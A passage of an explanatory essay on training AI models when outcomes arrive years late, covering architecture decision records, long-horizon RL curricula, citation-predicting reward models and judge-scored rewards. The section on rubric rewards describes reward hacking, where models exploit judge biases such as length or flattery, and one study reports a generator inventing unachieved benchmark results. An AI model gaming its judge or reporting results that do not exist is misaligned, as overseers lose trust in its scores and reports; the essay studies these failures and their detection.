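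Architects have some reliable cues, such as the extra bugs in tightly coupled files. But they make few comparable decisions, the feedback is slow, and they may leave before it arrives. At the company Sturtevant studied, the developers who worked mostly in the core, where they could best see its faults, were the most likely to leave. Research leads learn within days whether an experiment ran and improved a score. But they may need years to find out whether a line of research was worth pursuing, and they rarely learn what became of the ideas they turned down.

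Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals who are skilled at some of their tasks but not at others. An architect may be excellent at predicting whether a database query will be slow, because she can run it and see, but much worse at predicting which database the company will need in three years. Success at short-term tasks may make her confident about long-term ones, where feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous", so her confidence is a poor guide to whether she is right.

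Software architects do seem to get better with experience, and they probably learn from mentors, analogies and small projects as well as from their own long-term results. There is some evidence for this kind of learning in other professions. Firefighting commanders learn from fires they imagine and discuss as well as those they fight. Researchers also interviewed nurses who could recognise dangerous infections in newborn babies before blood tests came back positive. The researchers identified the cues these nurses relied on, confirmed them with nurses at another hospital and taught them to new staff, who then didn't need years of practice to discover them.

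But blood tests could confirm or contradict the nurses' judgements. A mentor can teach an architectural rule in an afternoon, but unless someone has checked the rule against results, it may just be a fashion. Small projects are better for learning how designs work. An engineer who changes one shared table and breaks three features quickly learns something about coupling, but not whether the start-up will grow enough to justify separate services. Studies of experts in system design have also replicated Klein's account of decision-making, in which people recognise a familiar pattern and test one option mentally. However, this kind of research usually identifies experts by asking their peers, so it can't establish whether the peers are right.

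Statistical models sometimes succeed where human intuition is poor. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which mechanical rules beat professionals in 63, did about as well in 65 and did worse in 8. These rules can detect weak cues and apply them consistently, but they require a measurable outcome, many similar cases and conditions stable enough for old cases to remain relevant. Consumer loans fit well because borrowers either repay or default, and a bank has many past loans. In software architecture, people dispute the outcomes of decisions, the cases differ in many ways, and the tools change within a few years.

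### Grading language models on recorded decisions

Some software teams record their architecture decisions in a common format, which at least provides a set of cases. *Can LLMs Generate Architectural Design Decisions?* (2024) describes an architecture decision record as a document that gives a problem's context, the decision and its expected consequences. The start-up might record that three features need the same data, that it chose a shared database, and that it expects faster delivery now and more coordination later. Researchers have continued to test how well language models can write these records, including in *DRAFT-ing Architectural Design Decisions using LLMs* (2025) and *Context Matters* (2026).

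A straightforward test is to give a model the context and compare its decision with the one in the record. *Context Matters* cites BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, which measure how closely one text matches another. Researchers developed them to evaluate translations and summaries. The simplest version of ROUGE calculates the share of words in the reference text that also appear in the model's text. Suppose the start-up's record reads "We will use one shared database for bookings, billing and reminders". A model that writes "We will use separate services for bookings, billing and reminders" matches 8 of the 11 words and scores 73%, although it recommends the opposite. The answer "Keep all data in a single store" agrees with the record but scores zero because it shares no words with it.

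A human or a judge model could compare the meanings instead, which would fix this problem, but the correct answer would still be whatever the team decided. Teams write these records when they make a decision, so the consequences they list are predictions. If Ernst and colleagues are right that most architectural debt comes from decisions that looked reasonable at the time, a model that reproduced those decisions perfectly would reproduce the debt too. A model that recommended a better design would score lower. High agreement is evidence that a model has learned what engineers usually choose in a given situation, which is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether they chose well. The model may also have seen public records during pretraining and be repeating them from memory.

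Later changes to a record are limited evidence of whether the original decision was good. Teams often mark an old decision as superseded when they replace it, and a developer who treats this mark as a sign of failure could mislabel good decisions. For example, a start-up might use a shared database for two years, grow to a hundred engineers and then switch to services. The shared database could have been what allowed it to grow. Another team might keep a bad design for ten years because replacing it costs too much, and its record would never change.

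*Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026) examines whether code in open-source projects follows recorded decisions, a question with a clearer answer. If the start-up has decided that only the booking code may write to the bookings table, then billing code that writes to it is a violation. The study measures accuracy, precision (the share of reported violations that are real) and recall (the share of real violations that the model finds). It also treats agreement between models as an indicator of reliability, which is riskier, because models that learned from similar text can make the same mistake. Code can also follow a bad decision, so these measures don't show whether the decision itself was good.

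### What can count as success

Some measures of an architecture's success, such as bug fixes and hours of work, are reasonably objective, but there is no agreed way to combine them into a judgment of the whole decision. *Artificial Intelligence for Software Architecture* (Bucaioni, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) lists 17 open problems from an earlier study that interviewed 32 practitioners. These include the lack of effective quantitative measures that apply to every system, and the lack of agreement on the value of refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. Sturtevant similarly notes that he measured the drawbacks of complexity but not its benefits, such as better performance, which can justify a complex design.

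If one design is quicker to build, easier to change and more reliable, and the other has no compensating advantage, nearly everyone will prefer it. The choice is harder when each design has advantages. Suppose separate services take the start-up four extra engineer-months to build in the first year and save one engineer-month per month from the second year onwards. If we count only engineer-months, the savings equal the extra work four months into the second year. But an engineer-month may be worth far more in the first year, when the company could fail, than in the third. So the founders, the investors and the engineers who maintain the code can agree on every figure and still disagree about which design to choose.

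Even if people agreed on a measure, they still would not know how the project would have turned out under the other option. If a perfect simulation showed them both futures, they could still disagree about which one they preferred.

Partial measures are available, and some of them take no time at all.

| Measure | When a company can calculate it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Whether code follows a recorded decision | As soon as the code exists | Whether the decision was sensible |
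| Coupling between files | As soon as the code exists | The benefits of the links, such as simpler queries |
| Bug fixes per file | After each release | Bugs that nobody reports, and the value of the features |
| Hours per change | After several months of changes | Whether customers wanted the changes |
| Extra maintenance cost of a known flaw | After the flaw has started to cost money | What another design would have cost |

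Companies already use measures like these. Nayebi, Cai and colleagues, working with the company BrightSquid, measured architecture debt by coupling across the whole system and the number and severity of design flaws. *A Case Study in Locating the Architectural Roots* describes work at SoftServe, which had inherited a system from another firm and maintained it for almost two years. The researchers identified groups of files with structural flaws, and SoftServe's architects confirmed them. They then used development data to calculate what the flaws were costing, estimated what refactoring would save and made a business case for it.

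To act on this evidence, SoftServe only needed to know whether a repair would pay for itself from then on. That question is narrower than whether the original architects had been wrong, and its answer can be measured. An AI agent could also get useful feedback on such questions, as long as no single measure became its whole reward. An agent rewarded only for low coupling might split the clinic software into thirty small services that score well but that ten engineers can't keep running.

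## Training experiments that lengthen the task

Finished projects supply few reliable labels, but researchers can study how task length affects training by taking tasks with known answers and varying the number of steps before the answer is checked. Training on long tasks from the start mostly fails, but starting with shorter tasks or dividing the long ones often works. Researchers don't yet know how far the resulting skill extends.

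### The same puzzle with more steps

Longer tasks are usually harder in other ways too, so a drop in performance could have several causes. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, isolated length by changing the number of actions a task needed while keeping the rules and the kind of reasoning the same. In Sudoku, for example, more empty cells mean more actions. The other tasks were Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way, and shopping on a simulated website. According to *horizon length*, labindex's entry on the study, the main model was Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, and further tests used a 4-billion-parameter model and commercial models.

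Lengthening the task was enough by itself to destabilise training. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary by a company that sells a search tool for research papers, reports that when the agent filled one cell per action, training held up on the shortest puzzles but collapsed on longer ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding successful sequences of actions and of working out which actions in them contributed to success.

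Reducing the number of separate decisions restored stability. In some experiments, the agent could bundle actions. At three cells per turn, for example, a puzzle with 45 gaps would take 15 turns. Letting the agent choose the size of each bundle worked better than fixing it. In other experiments, the researchers set subgoals, such as completing one 3×3 block, and rewarded each one separately, so a mistake in the last block no longer cancelled the credit for the first. With bundling, all 45 cells must still be right, but the credit is spread over fewer turns.

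WisPaper reports that agents trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could also solve puzzles with 45. This can happen because short puzzles are enough to teach accuracy on single steps, and that accuracy matters most on long puzzles. An agent that fills each cell correctly 95% of the time completes 28% of 25-cell puzzles and 10% of 45-cell puzzles. At 99% per cell, it completes 78% and 64%.

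The skill extended to puzzles with more cells, but the agents struggled when a puzzle needed a solving technique that was absent from training. According to labindex, training eventually collapsed when the researchers artificially lengthened the tasks again. So an agent may be able to carry out a task that is too long for it to learn from.

Training method may also matter more as tasks get longer. In *Agentic ESOpt*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Sudoku with 5, 10 or 15 empty cells and rewarded it only for completing the board. They compared reinforcement learning with evolution strategies, an older technique that adds random noise to a model's parameters, tests each altered copy on whole tasks, and moves the parameters in the directions that scored well. With similar amounts of computation, the two methods were competitive at 5 and 10 empty cells.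 At 15, evolution strategies scored 12.5 percentage points higher than the best run with group-relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method.

Zheng and colleagues expected this because the policy gradient sums a noisy term for every action, so under some simplifying assumptions its variance grows in proportion to the number of actions. Evolution strategies have no such sum because they credit the reward to a single parameter change that lasts for the whole rollout. But the test set had only 32 puzzles of each length, so 12.5 points is four puzzles.

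### Chaining school problems

Sudoku suits training on short tasks because the board always shows everything the agent needs, so Zheng and colleagues could leave out the earlier moves. In the chained maths problems of Motwani and colleagues, the model has to keep track of its own previous answers. In one chain, a babysitter's pay in the first problem determines the price of a wallet in the second, and the amount still needed to buy the wallet becomes the number of pages in a letter in the third. A program checks only the final answer.

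In their main experiment, Motwani and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model in five stages, from single problems to chains of five, with 200 updates per stage. For comparison, they also trained models with the same amount of computation on only single problems, a random mixture of lengths, or only chains of five.

| Training | Single problems | Chains of 2 | Chains of 3 | Chains of 5 | Chains of 8 |
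|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.79% | 35.06% | 20.07% | 3.57% | 0.00% |
| Single problems only | 86.80% | 37.14% | 21.43% | 3.87% | 0.00% |
| Random mixture, 1 to 5 | 82.80% | 12.66% | 2.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Chains of 5 only | 82.71% | 43.36% | 20.41% | 1.49% | 0.00% |
| Stages, from 1 up to 5 | 85.97% | 58.51% | 36.39% | 9.82% | 2.22% |

Training on single problems made the model better at them but barely helped with long chains. Training only on chains of five made it worse at them, probably because so few attempts earned a reward. The staged curriculum nearly tripled the success rate, to 9.82%.

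Each stage made the next one easier to learn. The model originally solved 6.70% of chains of four. After training only on chains of up to three, it solved 15.55%. If all the problems were equally hard, the chance that a group of eight rollouts contained at least one success would have risen from about 43% to 74%, so many more groups could contribute to learning.

The model also improved on unrelated tests. Its score rose from 5.10% to 10.52% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and from 22.90% to 47.10% on a set of logic problems, but fell slightly on geometry. *R-Horizon* (2025) uses a similar method, joining existing problems into long ones for both training and testing.

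Long examples are often scarce, so Motwani and colleagues also tried curricula with more short chains and fewer long ones. With a mild shift towards short chains, the model did about as well as with equal numbers, but it needed more total computation. More computation can therefore replace some long examples, but not all of them, as the single-problem results show.

### KLong and tasks of more than twelve hours

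School problems take a model seconds or minutes. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter agent to reproduce machine-learning papers. The agent reads a paper, writes the code and runs the experiments without access to the original code. A complete attempt can take more than 12 hours and produces more text than the model can process at once.

Training started with imitation. An automated pipeline collected papers from leading conferences, and an agent wrote a rubric for each, based on the paper and its official code. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet then produced thousands of demonstrations, and the researchers discarded those that failed their checks.

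Most of these demonstrations were still too long, so the researchers cut them into overlapping pieces. If a demonstration has 650 actions and each piece holds 200, with an overlap of 50, the pieces cover actions 1–200, 151–350, 301–500 and 451–650. Every piece also begins with the task description and the part in which the agent read the paper, so the model never imitates late actions without the context that explains their purpose.

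This step had the largest effect. On PaperBench, a benchmark of 20 papers, the average score rose from 38.63 to 55.92. The agent also worked for 732.7 turns instead of 114.9, and for nearly nine hours instead of one and a half.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning, raising the time limit from two hours to four and then six. When time ran out, the program stopped the agent and a judge model scored the unfinished code against the rubric. The agent could therefore learn from differences between unfinished attempts, although the scores are only as good as the judge and the rubric. The researchers again split each attempt into overlapping pieces and compared each piece's score with the average.

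Because of the time limit, most attempts ended at the same moment, and their results queued for the judge while the machines that ran the agents stood idle. Liu and colleagues used the idle machines to start attempts for the next round and carried unfinished attempts forward.

The average score was 57.29 with the two-hour limit, 58.65 with four hours and 62.59 with six. The later stages also followed more training, so the longer limits may not explain the whole increase. Imitation accounted for 17.29 of the 23.96 points gained overall, and reinforcement learning for the other 6.67. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which wrote the demonstrations, scored 69.75. KLong therefore depended heavily on a stronger model that could already do the work. Nobody has a comparable expert to imitate for architecture decisions, because so few engineers have a verified record of decisions that lasted.

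The reinforcement learning brought small gains outside PaperBench. KLong fixed 314 of 500 software bugs on one benchmark, compared with 304 after imitation alone, and solved 8 of 48 difficult terminal tasks, up from 7. On a security benchmark, its successes rose from 15 to 23 out of 300.

Other researchers have also found reasons to start with a tight limit. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes research agents whose budget grows in stages to 75 turns. Agents given the full budget from the start often lost the right line of research early, then took many low-quality actions that added noise to the training. *Elastic Horizon* compared fixed limits of 15 and 50 steps and found that, beyond a certain point, extra steps used more resources without a measurable gain in reward.

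Long training examples can also teach agents to keep going for too long. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares models trained on demonstrations of different lengths, labelled 4K to 16K. On one simple text-editing task, the 8K model succeeded in five of eight attempts, while the 16K model succeeded in three and took nearly twice as many steps per attempt. On another, the 16K model often produced a working script, noticed a minor formatting problem, and broke the script while trying to fix it. The same persistence helped on tasks that required recovering from errors.

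### Crediting single steps after the fact

Staged limits make some success likely early in training, but they don't show which actions contributed to it. Several methods are designed to identify those actions after an attempt is finished.

In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the model to reassess its own actions. After a successful attempt, their method, HCAPO, adds the outcome to the model's input and calculates how probable each action now appears. Actions that appear more probable than the attempt's average receive extra credit. Suppose three actions score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. The average is 0.4, so their ratios to that average are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75. HCAPO increases the first action's weight and leaves the other two unchanged, because a safeguard removes negative corrections from successful attempts.

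A 7-billion-parameter model trained with HCAPO had a 91.4% success rate on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, compared with 77.6% when trained with group-relative policy optimisation. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, HCAPO raised the rate from 66.1% to 73.8%.

The model scores each step knowing the result, so the scores reflect what it finds plausible as a cause, which may differ from the actual cause. Such mistakes are unlikely in household tasks, since an agent can't put a heated egg on the table without first finding the egg, but more likely in technical decisions. A model that knows the booking company succeeded may find its shared database a convincing reason for the success, much as engineers judge old decisions differently once they know the outcome.

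In *HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the model reads a complete failed attempt, picks out up to three steps that contributed to the failure, and writes advice for each. The training program then runs the model on those steps with the advice in its input, and adjusts the model to behave the same way without the advice. It does not train on the other steps, because most of them were either correct or consequences of an earlier mistake.

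On a benchmark of tool use over several turns, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 41.88% after this training, compared with 31.56% for group-relative policy optimisation. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, the figures were 18.46% and 7.49%. Yeo and colleagues also tested where to place the advice. On the tool-use benchmark, advice at the start of a new attempt raised success by 2.68 points, while the same advice just before the mistaken action raised it by 8.67. The method requires a model capable enough to diagnose its own failures.

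A value function could in principle assign credit before the outcome arrives, but it seems least reliable for decisions far from the outcome, where long tasks need it most. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Outcomes to Steps* by returning to the same point in a task, trying different actions and running each several times to estimate its true value. An ordinary learned value function ranked the actions less accurately the further they were from the end of the task, and its accuracy was close to chance for the most distant decisions. The researchers then added a separate prediction of whether the task would succeed, giving it more weight when it had recently been accurate. This raised success rates by up to 4.1 points.

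### How far does skill on short tasks extend?

Some researchers and forecasters expect agents that improve on short tasks to manage increasingly long ones, since long tasks consist largely of shorter tasks. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* argues that a task's length alone is a poor guide to the computation needed to learn it, because skills carry over from other tasks and curricula save so much training. Others expect successful rollouts to become too rare to learn from as tasks get longer.

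The Sudoku results favour the first view, as does the way each stage of the maths curriculum prepared the model for the next. The rise of METR's time horizon to about a working week also favours it, since commercial developers have evidently produced agents that can handle much longer tasks than most of those in these experiments. However, the measure doesn't isolate the effect of training on long tasks.

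Training on chains of five alone failed, which supports the second view, as does the instability that Kim and colleagues found. On some especially hard maths problems, only about 0.2% of rollouts were usable for training with a final reward, compared with about 95% with the partial credit that Fu and colleagues tested.

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports an experiment in which a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to complete four-step tasks perfectly by imitating demonstrations. It then completed only 25% of eight-step tasks and none of the sixteen-step ones. The later steps themselves were unfamiliar to the model, so accumulated mistakes don't fully explain the drop. Even when the researchers supplied the correct earlier steps, the model chose the right action after the fourth step only 68.8% of the time on eight-step tasks and 50.4% on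 sixteen-step tasks. At 68.8% accuracy per step, it would get four steps in a row right 22% of the time, which is close to the observed 25%. The model did better when it trained on tasks of the full length.

Reinforcement learning can introduce a further bias towards short attempts. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) points out that if only attempts within a certain length can earn a reward, the model learns to stop early. *From Player to Master* (2026) trained agents to learn from repeated games. Agents that practised over five turns played better in the long run than those that practised over two, and the gap widened as the games continued.

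The two views conflict less than they seem to. Successful rollouts become too rare to learn from when training begins with long tasks, and a curriculum can prevent this if the shorter tasks exercise the skills that the longer ones need. Shorter Sudoku tasks did so, because filling the fortieth cell is much like filling the tenth. Single maths problems gave no practice in carrying answers from one problem to the next, so training on them barely helped with chains of problems.

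The increases in task length in these experiments are also small. Sudoku agents went from at most 30 empty cells to 45, and the maths model went from chains of five to chains of eight, where it succeeded about 2% of the time. Going from a week's work to a year's would be roughly a fiftyfold increase. A curriculum might achieve that in many small steps, but each step would need longer tasks and a way to check them.

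### Why longer episodes don't remove the wait

A program can check a Sudoku board instantly, and even KLong's full tasks take about half a day. The start-up's database decision takes three years to judge, about 2,200 times as long. Longer time limits, bundled actions and subgoals would help little with that decision, because the agent's part of the work is already short.

HCAPO and HINT-SD both work in hindsight, so neither could be used until the full three years had passed. KLong avoided the need for complete attempts by scoring partial work, but its rubrics came from papers whose official code already existed, and the start-up has nothing similar. HCAPO would also reward different decisions depending on whether the model was given the chief executive's verdict or the lead engineer's.

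## Training on recorded outcomes and on judges' scores

A developer who can't wait three years for a result can train a model on old decisions whose results are already known, or reward it for something measurable today. Researchers have tried both, mostly on choices about research rather than software. Citation counts provide a large archive of outcomes, and judge models produce a score within seconds.

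### Teaching a model to predict citations

Research taste is skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to teach it by training a model to predict which of two papers researchers would cite more. Citations take years to build up, but the counts for older papers are already on record, so a program can check a prediction instantly.

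They started with 2.1 million papers posted on the public archive arXiv up to the end of 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, because older papers have had longer to collect citations and some fields cite more than others. They kept a pair only if the more cited paper led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own count. A paper with 40 citations could be paired with one that had 28, but not one that had 35. This left 720,341 pairs, about 83% of them in physics.

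The model, called Scientific Judge, reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and picks one. It receives a reward of 1 if it picks the paper with more citations and 0 otherwise, and group-relative policy optimisation uses these rewards to train it. Citation counts, which take years to accumulate, thus serve as a verifiable reward, much as a passing test suite does.

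The main test used 1,000 pairs of papers that were absent from training and had larger gaps in citations. The judge saw each pair in both orders and had to be right both times, so independent coin flips would score 25%. Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. GPT-5.4 was better on computer science, the field closest to software decisions, at 87.5% against 83.5%. Larger models and more training pairs both helped. The same model trained only on computer science papers reached 76.4% across all fields.

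Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train an idea generator, Scientific Thinker. It reads a recent, highly cited paper and proposes a follow-up as a title and abstract. These proposals have no citations, so the judge compares each idea in a group with every other idea. A group of eight takes 28 comparisons, and an idea that beats five of the other seven gets a score of 5/7.

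Three larger language models evaluated the generator by voting on which of two ideas would have more impact. The trained 30-billion-parameter generator beat its untrained version on 81.5% of the papers it started from, and on 83.0% of papers published after the training period. It won 61.0% of comparisons against GPT-5.2 and 58.5% against GLM-5, but 43.0% against Gemini 3 Pro.

In a control experiment, Tong and colleagues trained the generator against a judge that had not been trained on citation data, and the generator still beat the untrained version 73.0% of the time. So more than half of the improvement reported above, measured against an even 50%, didn't depend on citation data.

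### Three related systems

In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used a language model to extract the goal and the idea for reaching it, but not the results, from each of about 100,000 computer science papers. They sorted the papers into five classes by citations per year, from at most 0.32 to at least 40. Their reward model predicted the correct class for 48.0% of papers, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing. They then used the reward model to train an idea generator. Language models compared the generator's ideas with those in the original papers and judged 51.66% of them impactful, up from 30.66% before training. A generator trained only to imitate past ideas scored 26.61%, lower than the untrained one.

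Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to review machine-learning papers and rate them from 1 to 10. The reward was

R = 10 − 1.8 × |r − min(10, c/5)| + bonus

where r is the rating, c is the number of later citations, and the bonus is 4 if the paper has more than 150 citations and the rating is at least 7. A rating of 5 for a paper with 30 citations earns 10 − 1.8 × 1 = 8.2. The test covered 1,000 well-cited papers that one venue had rejected and another later published. Ranking them by the model's ratings gave a correlation of 0.776 with their ranking by citations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order (the paper also gives this figure as 0.762). The human reviewers' ratings gave 0.492. The model gave a rating of at least 7 to 10.2% of the most highly cited papers, and the human reviewers to 1.8%. This comparison is hard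 on the reviewers, because the set contains only papers that they turned down, and their job was not to predict citations.

*MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026) predicts citation counts one to five years ahead from a paper's title, abstract and date. It partly avoids the feedback delay by training on recent papers before their five years are up. For example, a model built to predict citations of papers from 2021 was trained on all five years of citation counts for papers from 2015, but only one or two years for those from 2019. The predicted ranking of papers from early 2021 had a correlation of 0.62 with their actual ranking five years later. For two-year citations of papers from early 2024, the correlation was 0.581 for MIRAI and 0.336 for GPT-4o.

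### From citations to good judgement

A paper can collect citations because its topic is fashionable, so a model that had only learned to recognise fashionable topics might do well on many of these tests. Tong and colleagues checked the judge's accuracy on pairs of papers on closely related topics, and on pairs linked to the same faculty member. Training still raised accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points, so the judge has probably learned more than which subjects and authors are popular. But its accuracy at predicting which papers would attract more attention online also rose, from 78.1% to 86.3%. Tong and colleagues accept that citations miss papers whose importance people recognise late.

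Kale and colleagues criticise this approach because the two papers in a pair have different goals, so the judge can rely on how popular a topic is or how the abstract phrases its results. Their reward model only partly avoids this problem. Each paper supplies just one idea for its goal, so the model may still learn to give popular goals a higher class. However, when the generator is trained, the ideas in each group share a goal, so a popular goal gives none of them an advantage.

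Rasool and colleagues acknowledge that their reward ignores differences between subfields, but defend citations as the most widely accepted measure of impact in their field. Li and Jacobson let their model learn such differences from the text. They also tried to predict PageRank, which gives more weight to citations from influential papers, but the correlation was lower, at 0.47.

Language models may also have read about a paper's success during pretraining. To check for this, Tong and colleagues used 194 pairs of papers from September to December 2025, after the release of the models they started from. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 81.4%, which memory of those papers can't explain. But they counted citations in July 2026, when the papers were roughly seven to eleven months old, so the test that best rules out memory measures short-term popularity. Memory is a general problem for long-term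 outcomes, because one that took five years to arrive is usually old enough for a current model to have read about it.

Li and Jacobson limited their training labels to what people could have known at the time and chose rival language models that predated the test papers, but the model that converts text into numbers for MIRAI is newer than the 2021 papers and may have learned something about their later reputation. Rasool and colleagues split their papers by submission year, which keeps later papers out of their own training data but not out of the pretraining data. Kale and colleagues used separate papers for the reward model and the generator to limit memorisation. But their training and test papers cover the same years, so the 48.0% doesn't measure how well the model predicts the future.

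None of the four archives includes ideas that nobody pursued. Only published work collects citations, so a model can't learn from citations whether researchers were right to drop an idea. ReviewGuard comes closest to covering dropped ideas because it includes rejected papers, but its test relies on the 2,365 of 10,253 rejected papers that could be matched to a later publication.

Citations also depend on how well someone carried out the idea. Abstracts of finished papers usually report results, and a generator can learn to report results that don't exist. One idea that Kale and colleagues present as an improvement includes a claim of "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", although the system existed only in that description.

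Rasool and colleagues could check their ratings against real citations because they rated real papers. The other three groups used language models to evaluate generated ideas. Tong and colleagues report that their panel identified the more-cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time, but that test didn't include papers written by a model trained to win such comparisons. The panel also compared ideas that its own members had written. Kale and colleagues took a majority vote of three OpenAI models, which disagreed widely. GPT-4.1 rated 81.80% of the trained generator's ideas impactful and GPT-5.1 only 19.90%, though all three models rated that generator highest.

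Li and Jacobson generated 32 ideas at a time and used either MIRAI or the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 to select one. Which selection did better depended on the judge. GPT-5.4 picked Claude's selection in 62% of comparisons and MIRAI's in 22%, while MIRAI, when used as the judge, picked its own in 96.3%. Li and Jacobson suggest tracking the ideas over time and comparing their citations, and Tong and colleagues suggest carrying out some of theirs. There is fairly good evidence that models can predict citations for finished papers, but until someone runs such tests, the evidence that this training produces better ideas will remain weak.

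A single score also hides disagreement between experts. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked seven quantum-algorithm researchers to choose between pairs of research proposals, and two of them made opposite choices on the same pairs. The paper's system also uses hindsight carefully. One model uses what happened after each proposal to revise the written rules that a second model applies when judging it. A screening step rejects rules that reveal the outcome, and the second model receives only what was available at the time. In one test, hindsight raised accuracy from 53.3% to 66.7%, but language models had supplied the reference answers.

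### What a software archive would need

Something similar might work for the start-up's database decision. A model that was shown how other companies' databases had turned out could revise the rules for an adviser that wasn't. This would take many descriptions of decisions as they looked at the time, including the options each team rejected. Each description would need an outcome measured after a fixed period, such as hours per change after three years.

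The archive would also need closely matched cases, such as two booking companies with ten engineers each and similar budgets that made different choices in the same year, one using a shared database and the other separate services. The archive would have to include failed companies too, but existing project records seldom cover those companies or the options that teams rejected. Collecting enough cases would also be difficult. Kale and colleagues trained their reward model on about 35,000 papers, and an organisation that documented 100 decisions a year would need 350 years to collect as many cases.

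Downloads of software packages are probably the nearest equivalent to citations, because they are public, dated and numerous. But developers choose a package mainly for what it does, and many never look at its internal structure. None of these studies trains a model on software outcomes, and Kale and colleagues mention software adoption only as a subject for future work. A large company with thousands of internal projects could build an archive of their outcomes without publishing it. It could also use MIRAI's method to combine one-year results from recent decisions with three-year results from older ones.

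### Rewarding a judge's score

When there is no archive of outcomes, a developer can reward what a judge model thinks of the work now, as KLong's developers did with unfinished code. If the judge scores each criterion of a rubric separately, as in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward is

reward = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

where sₖ is 1 if the work meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't, and wₖ is the weight of that criterion. Suppose a rubric for the start-up's design memo gives a weight of 3 to comparing both databases, 2 to estimating the cost of a later switch and 1 to clear writing. A clear memo that compares the databases but leaves out the cost of switching earns 4/6, or about 0.67. A memo that meets all three criteria earns 1, even if it recommends the wrong database.

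*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks the score down as

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise in a judge's scores tends to average out over many rollouts, but bias doesn't. Judge models tend to favour long answers, flattery and assertions that the answer is correct. If every memo gets the same undeserved bonus, group-relative training subtracts it along with the average. The harmful biases are those the model can exploit. For example, if a longer memo scores 0.1 more than an equally good short one, training makes longer memos more likely. Under this definition, reward hacking is a rise in the average bias as training goes on.

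Researchers detect it by having a stronger judge score the same work. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. The panel and the training judge apply the same rubric, so this comparison can reveal the training judge's mistakes but not faults in the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* compares two judges every 20 training steps. A stricter judge will give lower scores throughout, so a gap between the judges is a warning sign only if it widens during training.

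Research on these rewards has found both kinds of failure. *RubricArmor* (2026) summarises findings that models learn to satisfy the letter of a rubric while the overall quality of their work falls, and that they learn to exploit their judge's hidden biases. Earlier work with learned reward models found that training past a certain point lowered the score given by a more reliable reward model. The damage can be large, as it was when Fu and colleagues rewarded logically consistent steps in maths problems.

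One remedy, the method in *Rubric Dropout*, removes randomly chosen criteria at every training step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* instead repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. Such methods may bring the training judge's scores closer to those of a stronger judge. But the stronger judge also has to score the start-up's database without information on how it will turn out. Three frontier models could agree on a design that fails in its third year, and *Rubric Dropout* acknowledges that its stronger judge is not ground truth.

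### The surrogate index

A developer could choose early measurements by checking which ones predicted outcomes in the past. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, formalised this approach for programmes such as job training, whose effects on lifetime earnings appear only after a long delay. Their forecast is

μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

where Y is the late outcome, S is the set of early measurements, and X is what was known before the decision. E[Y | S, X] means the average outcome among past cases with those values. An analyst estimates μ from past cases where all three are on record, then applies it to a new experiment in which only S and X are available yet. For two options, a and b, the estimated effect is

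average of μ under a − average of μ under b

after adjusting for any differences in X. Athey and colleagues proved that this equals the true long-term effect if certain conditions hold.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three conditions. First, the choice between the options must be as good as random once X is taken into account. This fails if richer start-ups tend to choose separate services and X leaves out their budgets. Second, the surrogacy condition requires the early measurements to capture the whole effect of the choice, so that two companies with the same S and X have the same expected outcome whichever database they chose. Third, early measurements must predict late outcomes in the new cases as they did in the old ones.

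The method can work well when the early measurements are good. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared the index with actual revenue after 18 months. After the first month, the two gave indistinguishable estimates of the effect. But a policy that maximised revenue over the first one to six months was not detectably better than the status quo. This matters for training agents because a crude proxy, such as early revenue, is much easier to build than an index fitted to late outcomes.

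Suppose, as an invented example, that the start-up has records from many older software projects. It finds that teams that delivered more features per month in their first three months later needed fewer hours for a typical change. The three-year forecast is 50 − 5F hours per change, where F is the number of features per month. The start-up also tries both databases for three months.

| | Shared database | Separate services |
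|---|---|---|
| Features per month in the first three months | 6 | 4 |
| Tables that several parts of the program write to | 10 | 0 |
| Forecast from delivery speed alone | 20 hours | 30 hours |
| Actual hours per change after three years | 35 hours | 25 hours |

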